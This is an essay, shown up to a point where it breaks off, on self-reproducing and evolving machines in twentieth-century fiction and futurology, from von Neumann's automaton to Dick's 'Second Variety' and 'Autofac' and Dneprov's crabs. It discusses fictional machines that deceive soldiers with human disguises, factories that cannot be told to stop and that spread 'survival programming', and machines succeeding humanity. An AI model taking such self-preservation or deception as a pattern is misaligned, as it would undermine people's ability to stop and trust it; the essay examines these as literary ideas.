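# Machines evolving beyond human design in twentieth-century fiction and futurology

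## What a machine would need in order to evolve

From the 1950s to the end of the twentieth century, some novelists, engineers and astronomers described machines that build more machines, change over the generations, and become something nobody designed. In 1953 the American novelist Philip K. Dick wrote of claws, small killing machines whose underground factories produce new models without human help. Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, returned to the theme for more than twenty years, in both stories and predictions. Astronomers argued over von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would build copies of themselves from materials in other star systems. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that intelligent machines would succeed human beings and go on developing without them.

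Most of these writers used the word "evolution" with Darwin in mind, but it isn't obvious that the word fits machines. Car models improve from year to year, but cars leave no offspring, so something other than the car must carry the improvements from one model to the next. It therefore helps to start with what Darwin's idea requires, and then consider how a machine could meet those requirements.

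### The conditions for selection

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, which here usually means a machine, a factory or a program. For a population of replicators to evolve, its members must differ from one another (variation) and pass their differences on to their copies (heredity), and some must leave more copies than others because of those differences (selection).

None of these conditions requires a living body, and people noticed this very early. Around 1867, eight years after *On the Origin of Species*, the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating society an imaginary robot that could make others like itself. His short description, quoted in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), includes all the conditions. The robot's descendants "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances, from the parent",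 and those that best suit their surroundings will find fuel most easily and stay active longest.

A variant can spread through a population with only a small advantage. In an example population of 1,000 machines, 999 are ordinary and one has a slightly better gripper. In each cycle every machine builds its copies and then wears out. An ordinary machine leaves 2.0 copies and a variant leaves 2.1 on average. The ratio of variants to ordinary machines starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 2.1/2.0, or 1.05, per cycle. Variants make up half the population once 1.05ⁿ reaches 999, which takes n = ln 999 / ln 1.05, or about 142 cycles. After 47 cycles the better gripper is still on only about one machine in a hundred, but once it is on half of them, it reaches 99 percent in another 94 cycles.

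The 142 doublings in the example would multiply the population by more than 10⁴², and no planet has enough metal for that. Long before then, enemies, a shortage of parts or something else must remove machines or stop them from building. If both kinds suffer losses at the same rate, the ratio between them is unaffected and the figure of 142 still holds. If they don't, the outcome can reverse, because which design is better depends on the surroundings. A gripper that takes more metal to build, for example, is a handicap where metal is scarce.

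Heredity matters just as much. If the variant's copies all had the ordinary gripper, its advantage would end with it. Even occasional copying mistakes can cancel the advantage. If they spoil the gripper in one copy out of every 21, the variant leaves 2.0 good copies per cycle instead of 2.1, and is no better off than the ordinary machine. Selection therefore cannot preserve an improvement unless copying fidelity, the probability that a copy's instructions match the original's exactly, is fairly high. But at perfect fidelity, nothing new appears unless somebody introduces it deliberately.

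### Accident or design

Variation in machines can come from copying errors or directed redesign. A copying error is an unplanned change in the instructions that a machine passes to its copy, the counterpart of a mutation. In directed redesign, a person or another machine introduces the change deliberately. Writers on machine evolution differ more on the source of variation than on any other point, and they often don't say which of the two they mean.

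Copying errors can improve machines without any intelligence in the system, but the process is slow and wasteful. Most errors do harm or have no effect, and a rare useful one has to spread by outbreeding the rest over many cycles. A designer can reject a bad idea before anyone builds it, and can change several parts at once so that they still fit together. A designer who controls all the factories can also put the better gripper on every new machine in the next cycle instead of waiting for the 142nd. But the designer has to understand the machines, which is difficult if they are complicated.

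Selection can still operate on machines that are deliberately redesigned. If several machine designers each bring out their own models, and the models compete for metal, those that leave the most copies will come to predominate, whatever their designers were aiming at. The designers' foresight shapes the variants but does not determine which of them last. If a single designer instead decides what goes into production and scraps the rest, the process is ordinary engineering, however fast it runs.

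### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

All this assumes that a machine can copy itself. In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how one could. His fullest account for a general audience comes from lectures he gave in December 1949, which the University of Illinois Press published in 1966, nine years after his death.

Living things plainly reproduce, and over long ages they have given rise to descendants far more elaborate than themselves, but there seemed to be a good argument that machines could not do the same. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann told his listeners that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for building it, so complexity should decrease with each generation.

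To study the question, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of parts. He had described eight kinds of parts in talks to friends in June 1948: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a welding organ, a cutting organ, and a muscle that contracts. He warned that choosing the parts takes judgment, because allowing parts as capable as whole organisms defines the problem away, while insisting on starting from atoms means never reaching it.

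The machine carries its instructions as a chain of girders. A side piece at a link stands for one, and a bare link stands for zero. Von Neumann preferred a description to direct copying for a practical reason. The parts of a real machine connect in all directions, so a copier would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already dealt with, while it can go along a chain link by link. Write φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X. The automaton then has three components:

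- A, the constructor, takes any chain φ(X) and builds X out of the surrounding parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any chain and turns it into two identical chains, whatever the chain happens to describe.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on in the right order.

Now attach to A + B + C the chain that describes A + B + C itself. Reproduction runs as follows:

1. C starts B, which turns the one description into two.
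2. C starts A, which consumes one of the two and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring has a body and a full set of instructions, so it can reproduce too. (The parent has no instructions left, but the book's editor, Arthur Burks, points out that a copier that made three chains would fix this.) None of the components can reproduce by itself, and C can do little more than throw switches. The chain doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because A follows the chain while B only copies it.

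Heredity results from this double use. The machine can carry any extra equipment D, with D included in the description. If a random change then alters one element of A, B or C in the working machine, the machine will usually fail to reproduce. If the change is in the part of the chain that describes A, B or C, the machine still reproduces but its offspring are sterile. If it is in the part that describes D, the offspring have a modified D′ in place of D. They also inherit the altered chain, which B copies exactly, so their own offspring will have D′ too. Damage to D in a working machine is not inherited, because the constructor builds from the chain and not from the parent's body, so a machine that has lost its drill still builds offspring with drills.

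Von Neumann required a self-reproducing thing to be able to pass on mutations. This ruled out crystals, which make more crystal but which nobody counts as reproducing in the interesting sense. He was thinking of accidental mutations, and expected most of them to be lethal, but a designer could also rewrite the chain on purpose. The designer would have the greatest advantage over chance in the parts that describe A, B and C, where an accident nearly always ends the line of descent.

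Von Neumann concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make simpler machines, while one above that threshold can make machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had neither a good estimate nor a proper definition of complexity. The claim is believable because the constructor builds whatever the chain describes, which may include equipment far more elaborate than anything the parent has. Something still has to write the longer chain, but nothing else in the machine needs to change. The physicist Freeman Dyson emphasized this point thirty years later, in a remark that *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin's historical survey of such work, quotes with approval: "You have only to modify and extend the genetic instructions."

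The scheme supplies variation and heredity but not selection. Parts are unlimited, so the machines never compete for them, and nothing in the model makes D′ more or less useful than D. Von Neumann knew this. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he listed five main questions about automata, and the last was whether machines building machines could progress from simple types to complicated ones and from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He promised affirmative answers on construction and self-reproduction but held back on evolution, because nobody had clearly defined "efficient". He had told his Illinois audience that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without naming the surroundings it works in, and a gripper, likewise, can only be better in particular surroundings.

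He also saw an obstacle in the way people build machines. A computer of the 1940s stopped at its first error so that an engineer could find the fault. With 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, running for even seven hours between failures required an error rate of about one in ten trillion switchings. An organism on that plan, he said, "would not run for a millisecond". Living things carry on in spite of errors and work around the serious ones. A machine could evolve by accident only if it, too, kept running despite small copying errors. His own automaton could not repair itself, and he left the question of its energy supply for later. Before he died he worked out in detail only a more abstract version, on a grid of squares, in which a single machine and its instructions took up about 200,000 squares. According to *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran even a simplified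 form of it on a computer until 1995.

### Copying, evolving and manufacturing

*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) sorts self-reproducing machines by what people want from them. A standard-replicator only makes faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator also passes on variations, so that natural selection can act on its descendants. A maker-replicator is a manufacturing plant that produces other goods as well as copies of itself. Its appeal is economic, because a single machine sent to an asteroid could double a few times and produce a fleet for the cost of the first machine. Von Neumann's automaton is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator, because its offspring inherit changes to the description and D can be any product.

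The camps differ mainly in their attitude to evolution. People who hope to breed intelligent machines want them to undergo heritable change. Taylor and Dorin note that engineers who design maker-replicators usually regard such change as a danger, because the machines could develop abilities that nobody planned, and want safeguards against it. However, the labels refer only to the builder's intentions, and a factory that makes slightly imperfect copies of itself could begin to evolve even if nobody wanted it to.

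### Machines that design their successors

Fiction had dealt with the subject well before von Neumann. The English writer Samuel Butler speculated about the descent of machines in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines reproduce collectively, each kind helping to make others, and people breed them because they profit from it. As machines in later stories stopped needing people, writers had to replace the human breeder, generally with the machines' own intelligence.

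S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929, is the earliest pulp story about the long-term evolution of machines that Taylor (2024) has been able to find, according to *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*. Glenn (2010) summarizes its three episodes in *Radium-Age Robots*. In the first, a scientist, Dr. Tilwin, tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over humanity's privileges. By the second, intelligent machines are everywhere and hardly anyone has children. In the last, one of the few remaining humans is drawing a picture, which machines cannot do because it takes imagination, and faces execution for not finishing it properly. By then the machines can reproduce and design their own offspring. Taylor and Dorin's survey, *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, says Wright presents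 the takeover as the next stage of evolution, which only a war disastrous enough to wreck the world's machinery could have prevented. The story's contest is between machines and people, and neither summary suggests that one kind of machine wins out over another, so the machines seem to improve steadily by design rather than by selection.

John W. Campbell, soon to become the most influential editor in American science fiction, was much more explicit about the steps. In Campbell (1932), *The Last Evolution*, invaders from another star sweep the Earth with beams that kill every living thing but leave machines untouched. The thinking machines, loyal to humanity, pool their knowledge in a new machine, F-1. Following a hint from a human scientist, Roal, F-1 burns out its own generators building F-2, which is smaller and more powerful. F-2 judges that F-1 is not worth repairing, since "my type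 is better", and dissolves it. Later F-2 builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a globe of pure force. When the globe attacks F-2, a beam from the plant destroys the globe. A second attempt succeeds, and the new globe sends the invaders home, but too late to save mankind.

Campbell calls this evolution, and Roal is delighted that a machine "overnight leaps ahead" where flesh needs thousands of years. That speed comes entirely from directed redesign. Heredity also differs from von Neumann's scheme, because F-2 starts life with the memories of all earlier machines and so inherits what they learned. Roal does anticipate one of von Neumann's difficulties. He says that chemicals might mix by accident and start life, but a machine able to duplicate itself "could not happen by chance", and something alive had to build the first one. Von Neumann likewise did not address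 how his automaton originated. Selection in the story consists of F-2's verdict on F-1 and the destruction of one failed globe. In both cases a designer makes the choice, regardless of how many copies a machine might leave.

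## Weapons that redesign themselves: Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety"

Campbell's F-2 gives its reasons before it dissolves F-1, but in Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) the designers are far underground, where no character ever sees them at work. The soldiers on the surface have to guess at the designs from the machines that come out. Taylor and Dorin call the story the most explicit exploration of machine self-reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. It is explicit about the results, but readers have to piece together the process from a few paragraphs of background and from remarks by frightened people and by machines pretending to be people.

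### How the factories came to work alone

The story is set in northern France, six years into a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and a largely American United Nations force. The American governments have fled to a base on the Moon, and the Soviets move freely on Earth until the claws appear. The basic claw is a small metal sphere on treads with two spinning blades. It senses warmth, hides in the ash, and attacks the throat.

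At first the claws are slow, and the Soviets destroy them almost as fast as they crawl out of their tunnels. Technicians on the Moon work on better designs, and soon there are bigger and faster claws, some with feelers, some that fly or jump. The factories that build them, which once made atomic missiles, lie deep underground behind the Soviet lines, where supervision would be difficult. Later models repair themselves. By then automatic machinery is making the claws with no people nearby, because everyone considers it too risky to go near. All this takes less than a year. Major Hendricks, the American officer the story follows, notices more and more types he has never seen and supposes that the factories are doing all right. The Soviets discover that the factories have begun to invent their own designs after wounded men come begging at the bunkers and turn out to be machines.

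Dick never describes anyone deciding to give the factories this power. People hand over repair and production and then stay away. This is the weakest part of the story, because a plant that makes bladed spheres doesn't gain the ability to invent a convincing child just because its operators have left. The technicians must have built in some general ability to design, and Dick doesn't say what it was or why they wanted it. He had no examples to draw on. As late as 2018, Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific work on self-designing machines, though programmers have since built coding agents that rewrite their own code.

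A corporal in the opening scene excuses the invention of the claws by saying, "If we hadn't invented them, they would have," and Hendricks hears almost the same words from one of his own men a little later. The UN side was desperate, but little in the story supports this claim about the Soviets. After almost a year of fighting claws, they have none of their own, and they respond to the new types by asking for talks. The excuse also covers only the decision to build claws. Leaving the factories unwatched was a separate choice, and Rudi, a Polish conscript in the Soviet army, blames the Americans for letting the claws "stamp themselves, repair themselves".

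UN soldiers tolerate the claws because they wear tabs, metal wristbands whose hard radiation disables any nearby claw until the wearer has moved on. The tab does not identify its wearer as a friend, and the claws hunt anything warm, including rats and any UN soldier who loses a tab. The tab was therefore an obstacle to the claws' task, not part of it. A designer whose only aim was a deadlier claw would remove that obstacle, and so would blind selection, if claws that resisted radiation left more copies. The new varieties have a lead lining, so the tabs no longer affect them. The old spheres still shrink back from Hendricks near the end of the story, so the factories have evidently not refitted them. If the technicians had made sparing their own side part of the claws' purpose, a designer pursuing that purpose would have had a reason to keep that restraint.

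### Four disguises

The new machines carry type plates, and the soldiers call the types varieties. Four turn up in the course of the story.

| Variety | Disguise | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| First, the Wounded Soldier | A huge man with one leg, a crutch and an arm in a sling | The duty to take in an injured comrade |
| Second, Tasso | A young woman living alone in a cellar near the Soviet bunkers | Desire and loneliness, and later Hendricks's hope of rescue |
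| Third, David | A stunted boy holding a teddy bear, itself a weapon | Pity for children |
| Fourth, Klaus | An Austrian conscript | Trust between soldiers who share a danger |

The Wounded Soldiers and Davids attack in numbers. One of them gets a bunker to open and then lets in the rest. David joins Hendricks on the road and doesn't harm him, probably because, as Rudi suggests, Hendricks might lead him to a bunker. Tasso and Klaus stay among people for much longer. Men from the Soviet bunkers visit Tasso in her cellar, and Klaus passes as Rudi's comrade until he shoots Rudi, whom he accuses of being the still unknown Second Variety. Rudi's body is flesh and bone, which shows that he was human. Tasso then rescues Hendricks from a crowd of Davids, destroys Klaus, and persuades the injured major to give her his one-seat escape rocket and the signals that will guide it to the Moon Base. Hendricks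 learns that she is a machine only when two more Tassos walk toward him.

Deception of this kind also evolves in nature. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the answering flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. A female that flashes badly catches fewer males and tends to leave fewer offspring, so the imitation can improve without a designer. The soldiers in Dick's war apply a similar pressure by shooting anything that looks like a machine and letting in children and the wounded. Klaus explains that as long as the claws looked like machines, soldiers could pick them off easily.

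The war has made real children so strange that a crude copy like David passes for one. He refuses food, has no expression, and, when Hendricks asks what he was waiting for in the ruins, answers "To catch things." Hendricks explains away each oddity, supposing that radiation has stunted the boy, that he is a mutant with a special diet, or that six years of living this way have left him withdrawn.

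The Davids give themselves away because they are identical. The Soviet photographs show two of them, then three, all alike down to the ragged bear. Seeing a pair makes it clear that they are machines, which an afternoon with a single David did not. Slight differences in face or clothing would make the type far harder to recognize. Fireflies naturally vary, but the factory builds every David to the same pattern. Because the Davids don't differ, only luck determines which ones get past the soldiers' guns, and the disguise can't improve through selection.

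### What the factories could have learned

The improvement must come from directed redesign, because selection alone would be too slow. In the earlier example of the better gripper, a five percent advantage needed 142 cycles to reach half the population. If the factories completed a cycle every day, the claws' one year of service would allow two or three such changes in succession, far fewer than it would take to produce a talking boy with convincing skin.

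The factories may learn from results rather than design by foresight alone. Klaus says that each kind of claw was better than the last and got past more of the defenses, which suggests that news of the fighting reaches the factories. Dick never shows this news arriving, but he does show machines that could carry it. A large robot with eyepieces on stalks directs the small claws as they cut up a dead Russian and take the pieces away, though nobody knows where or why. Another robot of the same kind enters a Soviet bunker, kills a platoon and comes back out, having at least seen the inside.

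The designs are uneven evidence that the factories used reports from the surface. The lead lining defeats the tabs, but the claws' original plans presumably recorded their weakness to radiation, so a factory could have corrected it without such reports. David is harder to explain this way, because plans for a bladed sphere contain nothing about how soldiers feel toward children. Either a factory got this information from claws that had watched the soldiers, or the technicians had stored a great deal about human beings in the machinery from the start.

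Klaus's account is also weak evidence that the machines improved steadily, and not only because he is a machine with something to hide. Tasso is the Second Variety and David the Third. Tasso drinks coffee, asks for cigarettes and keeps up a conversation for a day and a half, while David can barely manage a sentence. If the numbers follow the order of manufacture, the factories built a superb impostor and then a much cruder one, perhaps because a David may be easier to make in large numbers. Klaus calls David the most effective type, but people can only rank the types they have caught. When the Soviets sent their messenger to the Americans, they knew only of the Wounded Soldier, although Tasso was already receiving visitors from the Soviet bunkers.

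### Claw, variety or factory

Unlike von Neumann's automaton, a claw does not reproduce. Its description stays in the factory and survives if the claw is destroyed. Heredity in the story therefore takes place in the factories, which keep old designs in production and add new ones.

Tasso remarks that each variety comes from a different factory and that the varieties don't seem to work together. She lies about nearly everything else, but suppose she is right about this, and that one factory makes 100 Davids a day and another makes 100 Wounded Soldiers. If a Wounded Soldier lasts two days before somebody shoots it and a David lasts twenty, there will soon be about 200 Wounded Soldiers and 2,000 Davids in the countryside. Both factories will still be making 100 a day next year, using the same designs, because how long the machines survive has no effect on what the factories make. An observer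 who saw only the machines in the field could mistake this for a superior design crowding out an inferior one.

For David's success to matter, the factory that makes him would have to gain by it. It might receive more metal, other factories might adopt its plans, or the machines might build a second factory on the same pattern. Dick mentions none of these. His factories are converted missile plants, and neither humans nor machines build another. (His "Autofac", published two years later, has automatic factories that reproduce.) The factories in "Second Variety" make machines unlike themselves, so strictly the story has no replicators, unless one counts the claws and factories together as a single system that maintains itself, as Butler thought machines reproduced collectively.

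Selection can still act on the factories, because when enemies wreck one, its designs disappear too. But perhaps four factories make human-looking machines, or a few more if some are undiscovered, and losing one or two out of so few can't shape a design in any detail. Nearly everything interesting about the varieties must therefore come from whatever designs them.

### The lizard and Lysenko

On the walk back to the American lines, Hendricks, Klaus and Tasso see a lizard that is exactly the color of the ash. "Perfect adaptation," says Klaus. "Proves we were right. Lysenko, I mean."

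Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who destroyed Soviet genetics, rejected genes and held that plants and animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. He claimed, for instance, that chilling the seed of winter crops before sowing would change their heredity as well as raise yields. When the method failed, he blamed enemies, some of whom died as a result. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how he came to deny that members of a species compete with each other, and to treat direct adaptation rather than selection as the main cause of evolution. In August 1948, four years before Dick finished "Second Variety", Lysenko used a session of the Soviet agricultural academy, with Stalin's backing, to end genetic research and teaching in the country.

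Lysenko particularly disliked the role genetics gives to chance. In his closing remarks to the session, he complained that his opponents' science "is built only on chance" and so gives farmers nothing to plan by (Lysenko, 1948, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*). He also attacked the view, associated with the German biologist August Weismann, that living things contain a separate hereditary substance that the body's experiences don't alter. He showed the audience tomatoes from grafted plants as proof that any part of a living body can transmit heredity.

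Natural selection can explain the lizard's color, so the lizard doesn't prove Lysenko right. Birds find it harder to spot an ash-colored lizard on ash, and if the color is hereditary, the survivors' young will have it too. Lysenko's doctrine fits the claws much better. Von Neumann's automaton fits Weismann's division, since its offspring don't inherit damage to the parent's body. But a factory that receives reports can change later machines in response to what happened to earlier ones. When a tab stops one claw, the factory gives the whole next batch a lead lining. This requires no lucky accident, and the unshielded claws don't have to die out. The change is a useful response to the surroundings that later machines inherit, which is what Lysenko wrongly claimed for wheat. It is hard to say whether Dick intended the parallel, because he gave the line to a machine posing as a Soviet soldier,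 and a real Soviet soldier in 1952 might well have said it.

The story even fits, in an odd way, the claim that members of a species don't compete with each other. No David attacks another David and no Tasso attacks another Tasso, so any rivalry is between varieties.

### A new species, or machines with a job

On the first night at Tasso's cellar, Hendricks wonders aloud whether the new types are the beginning of a new species, "The race to come after man." Rudi replies that the claws are mechanical killers and can do nothing else: "They're machines with a job." Hendricks concedes that it looks that way for now, but says that once there are no people left to destroy, "their real potentialities will begin to show". When Rudi objects that he is talking as if the claws were alive, Hendricks asks whether they aren't. Rudi repeats that they are machines that look like people.

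Given what the men know that night, Rudi has the better case. All the changes they have heard of affect how the claws reach people, not what the claws do when they arrive. Tasso later makes the same point, that the claws do what the Americans designed them to do. But a population of machines could go on killing for a thousand generations and still evolve in every other respect. Whether the claws are alive doesn't affect whether they can evolve, either. Hendricks's better argument is about the end of the war. So far, claws have been better or worse according to their success against human beings. Once the humans are gone, the factories will presumably still be running, and the only opponents left will be machines from other factories.

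Hendricks comes back to this in the last moments of the story. Tasso had thrown a bomb from her belt at the Davids and Wounded Soldiers pouring out of the American bunker. "We designed it," she told him, and he took her to mean the Russians. Now a line of identical Tassos is coming up the slope, each with a bomb at the belt, and he realizes that the factory behind the Second Variety must have made the bomb to destroy the other varieties. The thought cheers him a little. If he is right, the machines have acquired an aim that nobody gave them, and they now need different qualities, because a child's face offers no protection against an opponent that feels no pity.

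Hendricks may be wrong that the machines designed the bomb to use against each other. It works by concussion and can hurt people too, as his internal injuries and useless arm show. Throwing it also helped Tasso win his trust and reach the Moon, which was worth more to the machines than the Davids she destroyed. A machine that passes for human sometimes has to attack other machines, and Klaus's firing on them isn't usually taken as a sign of conflict. The first Tassos to come for Hendricks also seem to be travelling with the David and the Wounded Soldier ahead of them, and their bombs are still on their belts. However, Tasso destroyed Klaus while Hendricks still believed he was human. She may have done so because of rivalry between factories, or because she wanted Hendricks to herself.

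Hendricks is at least right that the bomb's designers knew about the other types, since it worked on them and Tasso had it ready. This is hard to reconcile with Tasso's remark that a machine of one variety might not know what the others were like. SFF Remembrance, a review site, offers two readings of the closing line. In the more hopeful one, the claws may wipe each other out now that they have disposed of humanity. In the other, the machines carry on the destruction that people began, with no end in sight.

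### What the sequel and the film change

Dick chose the first outcome almost at once. The manuscript of a sequel, "Jon's World", reached his agency on October 21, 1952, less than three weeks after "Second Variety", according to the fan site Philip K. Dick Fans. According to the summary in The World Dick Made's *Jon's World*, the claws drive most of humanity off the Earth and then fight until they have destroyed themselves. So the contest that Hendricks inferred from the bomb does take place, and no variety wins it. Selection can favor a design only if some copies of it survive, and machines that all become better at destroying one another may leave none to inherit the improvement or succeed humanity.

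The sequel also weakens the soldiers' excuse that the Russians would have invented the claws if the Americans had not. Years after the war, two men travel back in time to fetch the papers of Schonerman, the scientist who invented the claws' artificial brain, because the survivors want worker robots to help them rebuild. Schonerman dies by accident during the visit, and the travelers return to a peaceful world in which no one, including the Russians, ever invented the claws.

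*Screamers*, Christian Duguay's 1995 film of the story, moves the war to a distant mining planet and changes how the machines work. The tabs hide a soldier's heartbeat from the machines instead of disabling them, so a machine could defeat the tabs with a better sensor but not with a lead lining. One machine downloads data from the computer at the enemy's headquarters, which gives a definite route, missing from Dick's story, by which information from the war could reach the designers. The factories remain a mystery. In a line quoted in No Ripcord's *Screamers*, one soldier complains that the machines are "breeding like rabbits" and that nobody knows how. The largest change comes at the end, when the film's counterpart of Tasso turns on her own double to save the hero, because she has fallen in love with him. No Ripcord points out that the story contains nothing like this capacity for love.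 Two machines with the same face can therefore want different things in the film, whereas the Tassos who come up the hill in a line in Dick's story are all alike.

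## Machines competing for metal: "Autofac" and "Crabs on the Island"

The factories in Dick's "Autofac" (1955) run short of materials on a planet already running out of ores, whereas those in "Second Variety" never seem to. In "Crabs on the Island," written three years later by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, metal crabs have only a few heaps of ingots to build with. The machines in both stories eventually take metal from one another. Those that can keep their own metal and seize their neighbors' then outlast those that can't, without a designer having to choose between them.

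### A network that can't be told to stop

In "Autofac," a planetwide network of automatic factories, mostly underground, takes over supplying the population early in a war called the Total Global Conflict. Five years later the war is over, but driverless trucks still bring food, clothing and razor blades to the settlements. The Institute of Applied Cybernetics once had complete control of the network, but the war wiped out the knowledge of how to communicate with it. The network has used up half a dozen basic minerals, and its search teams are constantly looking for more.

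Three men try to get a message through to the factory. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They load the goods back on, and the truck dumps them again. Finally they spit out the milk in front of the truck and write on the complaint form that it is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase. The factory has no such defect on its list, so it sends a talking machine to investigate.

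This machine tells them that the network will begin to shut down when its production merely duplicates production outside it. Its sampling finds no outside production, so it carries on. The rule keeps the factories from abandoning people who can't yet feed themselves, but the network owns all the equipment. There are no cows left, and only the network can make synthetic milk. People need its machines to produce milk, but can't have them until they are already producing it. Under such a rule, the factories can go on forever without any will to survive, because their own success prevents the condition for stopping from being met.

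### The tungsten trap

The men beat the talking machine to pieces. Another one arrives and objects to the waste, because raw materials are dangerously low. O'Neill, who leads the attempt, starts to wonder which material the factories are shortest of, and what they would fight for.

Normally the factories don't fight over anything. Each has its own region, and machines from different factories ignore each other. From a helicopter, O'Neill watches one factory's exploring crew meet another factory's line of ore carts, swerve slightly and carry on. A factory that is slow to find ore loses nothing to a quicker neighbor, so speed doesn't affect which factories last.

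The survivors analyze back orders and find that Detroit and Pittsburgh have both run out of tungsten. They strip the metal from cutting tools, magnets and surgical instruments in all the settlements, and pile it where the two factories' search areas overlap, equally far from both. Pittsburgh's search-bugs find it first. Its carts are hauling off the last pieces when a Detroit machine rams the leading cart at full speed. Before the men are home, both sides are bringing up guns. Deliveries to the settlements stop, and Detroit and Pittsburgh start forming alliances.

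Dick specifies that the factories are equal in all respects, so at first none has a better design, and Pittsburgh reaches the tungsten first by luck. Differences appear once the fighting starts. Atlanta sends machines that bore through the ground, and San Francisco sends flying projectiles that circle like hawks. Thirteen months later, one of these projectiles waits above the battered Kansas City factory while a single ore cart limps home with some scrap. The factory, which might have kept its door shut if it had needed metal less badly, opens it for the cart, and the projectile dives in behind and explodes.

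### Where the seeds come from

O'Neill and another survivor, Morrison, find a sealed level still operating under the ruins. It sends pellets up a tube to a nozzle hidden among rocks, which turns as it fires to scatter them. One pellet has split open, and machinery smaller than ants is crawling out of it and building. The machinery from another pellet has nearly finished a miniature replica of the factory.

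Selection can't have produced these seeds. The war destroys factories, but none of the survivors copies itself until the seeds are launched. Srinivasan (2001), in *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, writes that the network "has evolved the ability to reproduce" and that its seeds build improved factories. The network has evolved only in the loose sense that car models evolve, and O'Neill sees a copy of the old factory, with no sign that it is any better.

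The engineers may have planned the seeds from the start. The *Autofac* page on Philip K. Dick Fans quotes a summary by the critic Hazel Pierce, in which the factories can rebuild themselves elsewhere as a last resort, and defeat people by the complexity of their "survival programming". Engineers who expected bombs had good reason to include such a measure, and nobody would have seen it before if only the ruin of a factory could trigger it. A stored plan would also explain the microscopic machinery, which is unlike anything else the factories send out.

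Still, redesign under attack fits more of what Dick shows. When O'Neill shorted out the fence around the Chicago factory, it immediately built a better one. By the end of their war the factories have more powerful bombs than people used in theirs, so they can evidently invent. O'Neill also knows that they had begun dividing themselves into independent sections, so that a surviving repair unit might put the whole factory back together. Seeds that rebuild the factory elsewhere extend the same defense. Dick's 1976 comment, quoted on the same page, also tends to support this reading. He had been thinking that fully automated factories "might begin to show the instinct for survival" that living things have, and perhaps arrive at similar solutions. If the factories only begin to show this instinct, presumably nobody installed it.

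Selection could begin after the story ends. There will soon be many small factories in a world short of metal, and nobody has assigned them separate regions. Seeds land by chance, and their copies don't inherit the location. But if other wrecked factories are launching their own seeds, the designs will differ, and those that can use poorer scrap should spread. People are also in a better position than before, because they have grown wheat and made rough clothes during more than a year without deliveries. If a new factory keeps the old stopping rule and samples the district, it will find outside production for the first time, but it won't find anyone making goods such as razor blades.

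### One crab and seven crates of metal

Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press (2018). In his *Crabs on the Island* (1958), a military engineer named Cookling and the narrator, Lieutenant Bud, land on a round, parched island less than two miles across. Their schooner will return in twenty days. Seven of their ten crates contain only ingots of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days wheeling the ingots around the island in a barrow and leaving them in heaps, some of all three metals and others of just one. They bury a few of the heaps. Cookling says they are going to test Darwin's theory.

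The last crate holds a machine shaped like a crab, with a mirror on its back that turns to follow the sun. It weighs at most ten pounds in the English translation and at most three kilograms in the Bulgarian one, *Раци плъзват из острова*. Sunlight charges its battery. The crab cuts up ingots with an electric arc, shapes the pieces in a mouth that serves as a workshop, and assembles them into a new crab on a platform that slides out from under its belly. The finished crab then steps off onto the sand. Taylor and Dorin would call a machine completely self-reproducing if it also collected and processed its own raw materials. The crab does this only in part, because it makes the silicon for its solar cell from sand but needs somebody else to smelt the iron.

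There are two crabs on the first morning and eight by evening. Cookling explains that they are a weapon. If released secretly on enemy territory, they would turn every tank, gun and aircraft into more crabs.

### Copies of copies

Cookling relies on competition between the crabs, rather than his own work, to improve the design. On the fifth day Bud sees two crabs fight over a piece of buried zinc, and the winner cuts up the loser and builds a new crab from the parts. Cookling is delighted because he expects the best crabs to survive. Bud objects that the crabs are all the same. Cookling replies that no factory can make even two identical balls for a bearing, and a crab is far more complicated. Each crab also has a device that compares the copy it is building with its own body, so it reproduces its own errors instead of returning to the original design.

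Each crab copies its own body directly, with no separate description to work from, which is the method von Neumann avoided. By Cookling's account, a crab with a bent claw should build crabs with bent claws, and each generation should add its own small errors to those it inherited. The crabs therefore vary a great deal, and unlike in "Second Variety", no intelligence produces the variation.

Bud then asks about copies so faulty that they can't reproduce. Cookling doesn't mind them, because better crabs will use them for metal. His answer holds as long as the parents keep working, since a failed copy then wastes some time but other crabs recover the metal.

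Some of the changes are easier to believe than others. One night Bud hits an unusually large crab with a crowbar and gets an electric shock, which he takes to be an evolved defense. One misplaced wire could electrify a crab's casing, and this would also protect it from other crabs' claws, at least if it didn't drain the battery. The crabs' growth is harder to believe, because the largest end up taller than a man. If the first crab stood a foot high, a six-foot descendant would need about sixty copyings in a row that each came out three percent too big, since 1.03⁶⁰ is roughly 6. At the crabs' initial rate of three doublings a day, that would take all twenty days. Errors alone would make as many copies too small as too big, so something on the island must favor size to keep the crabs growing for that long.

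### When the metal runs out

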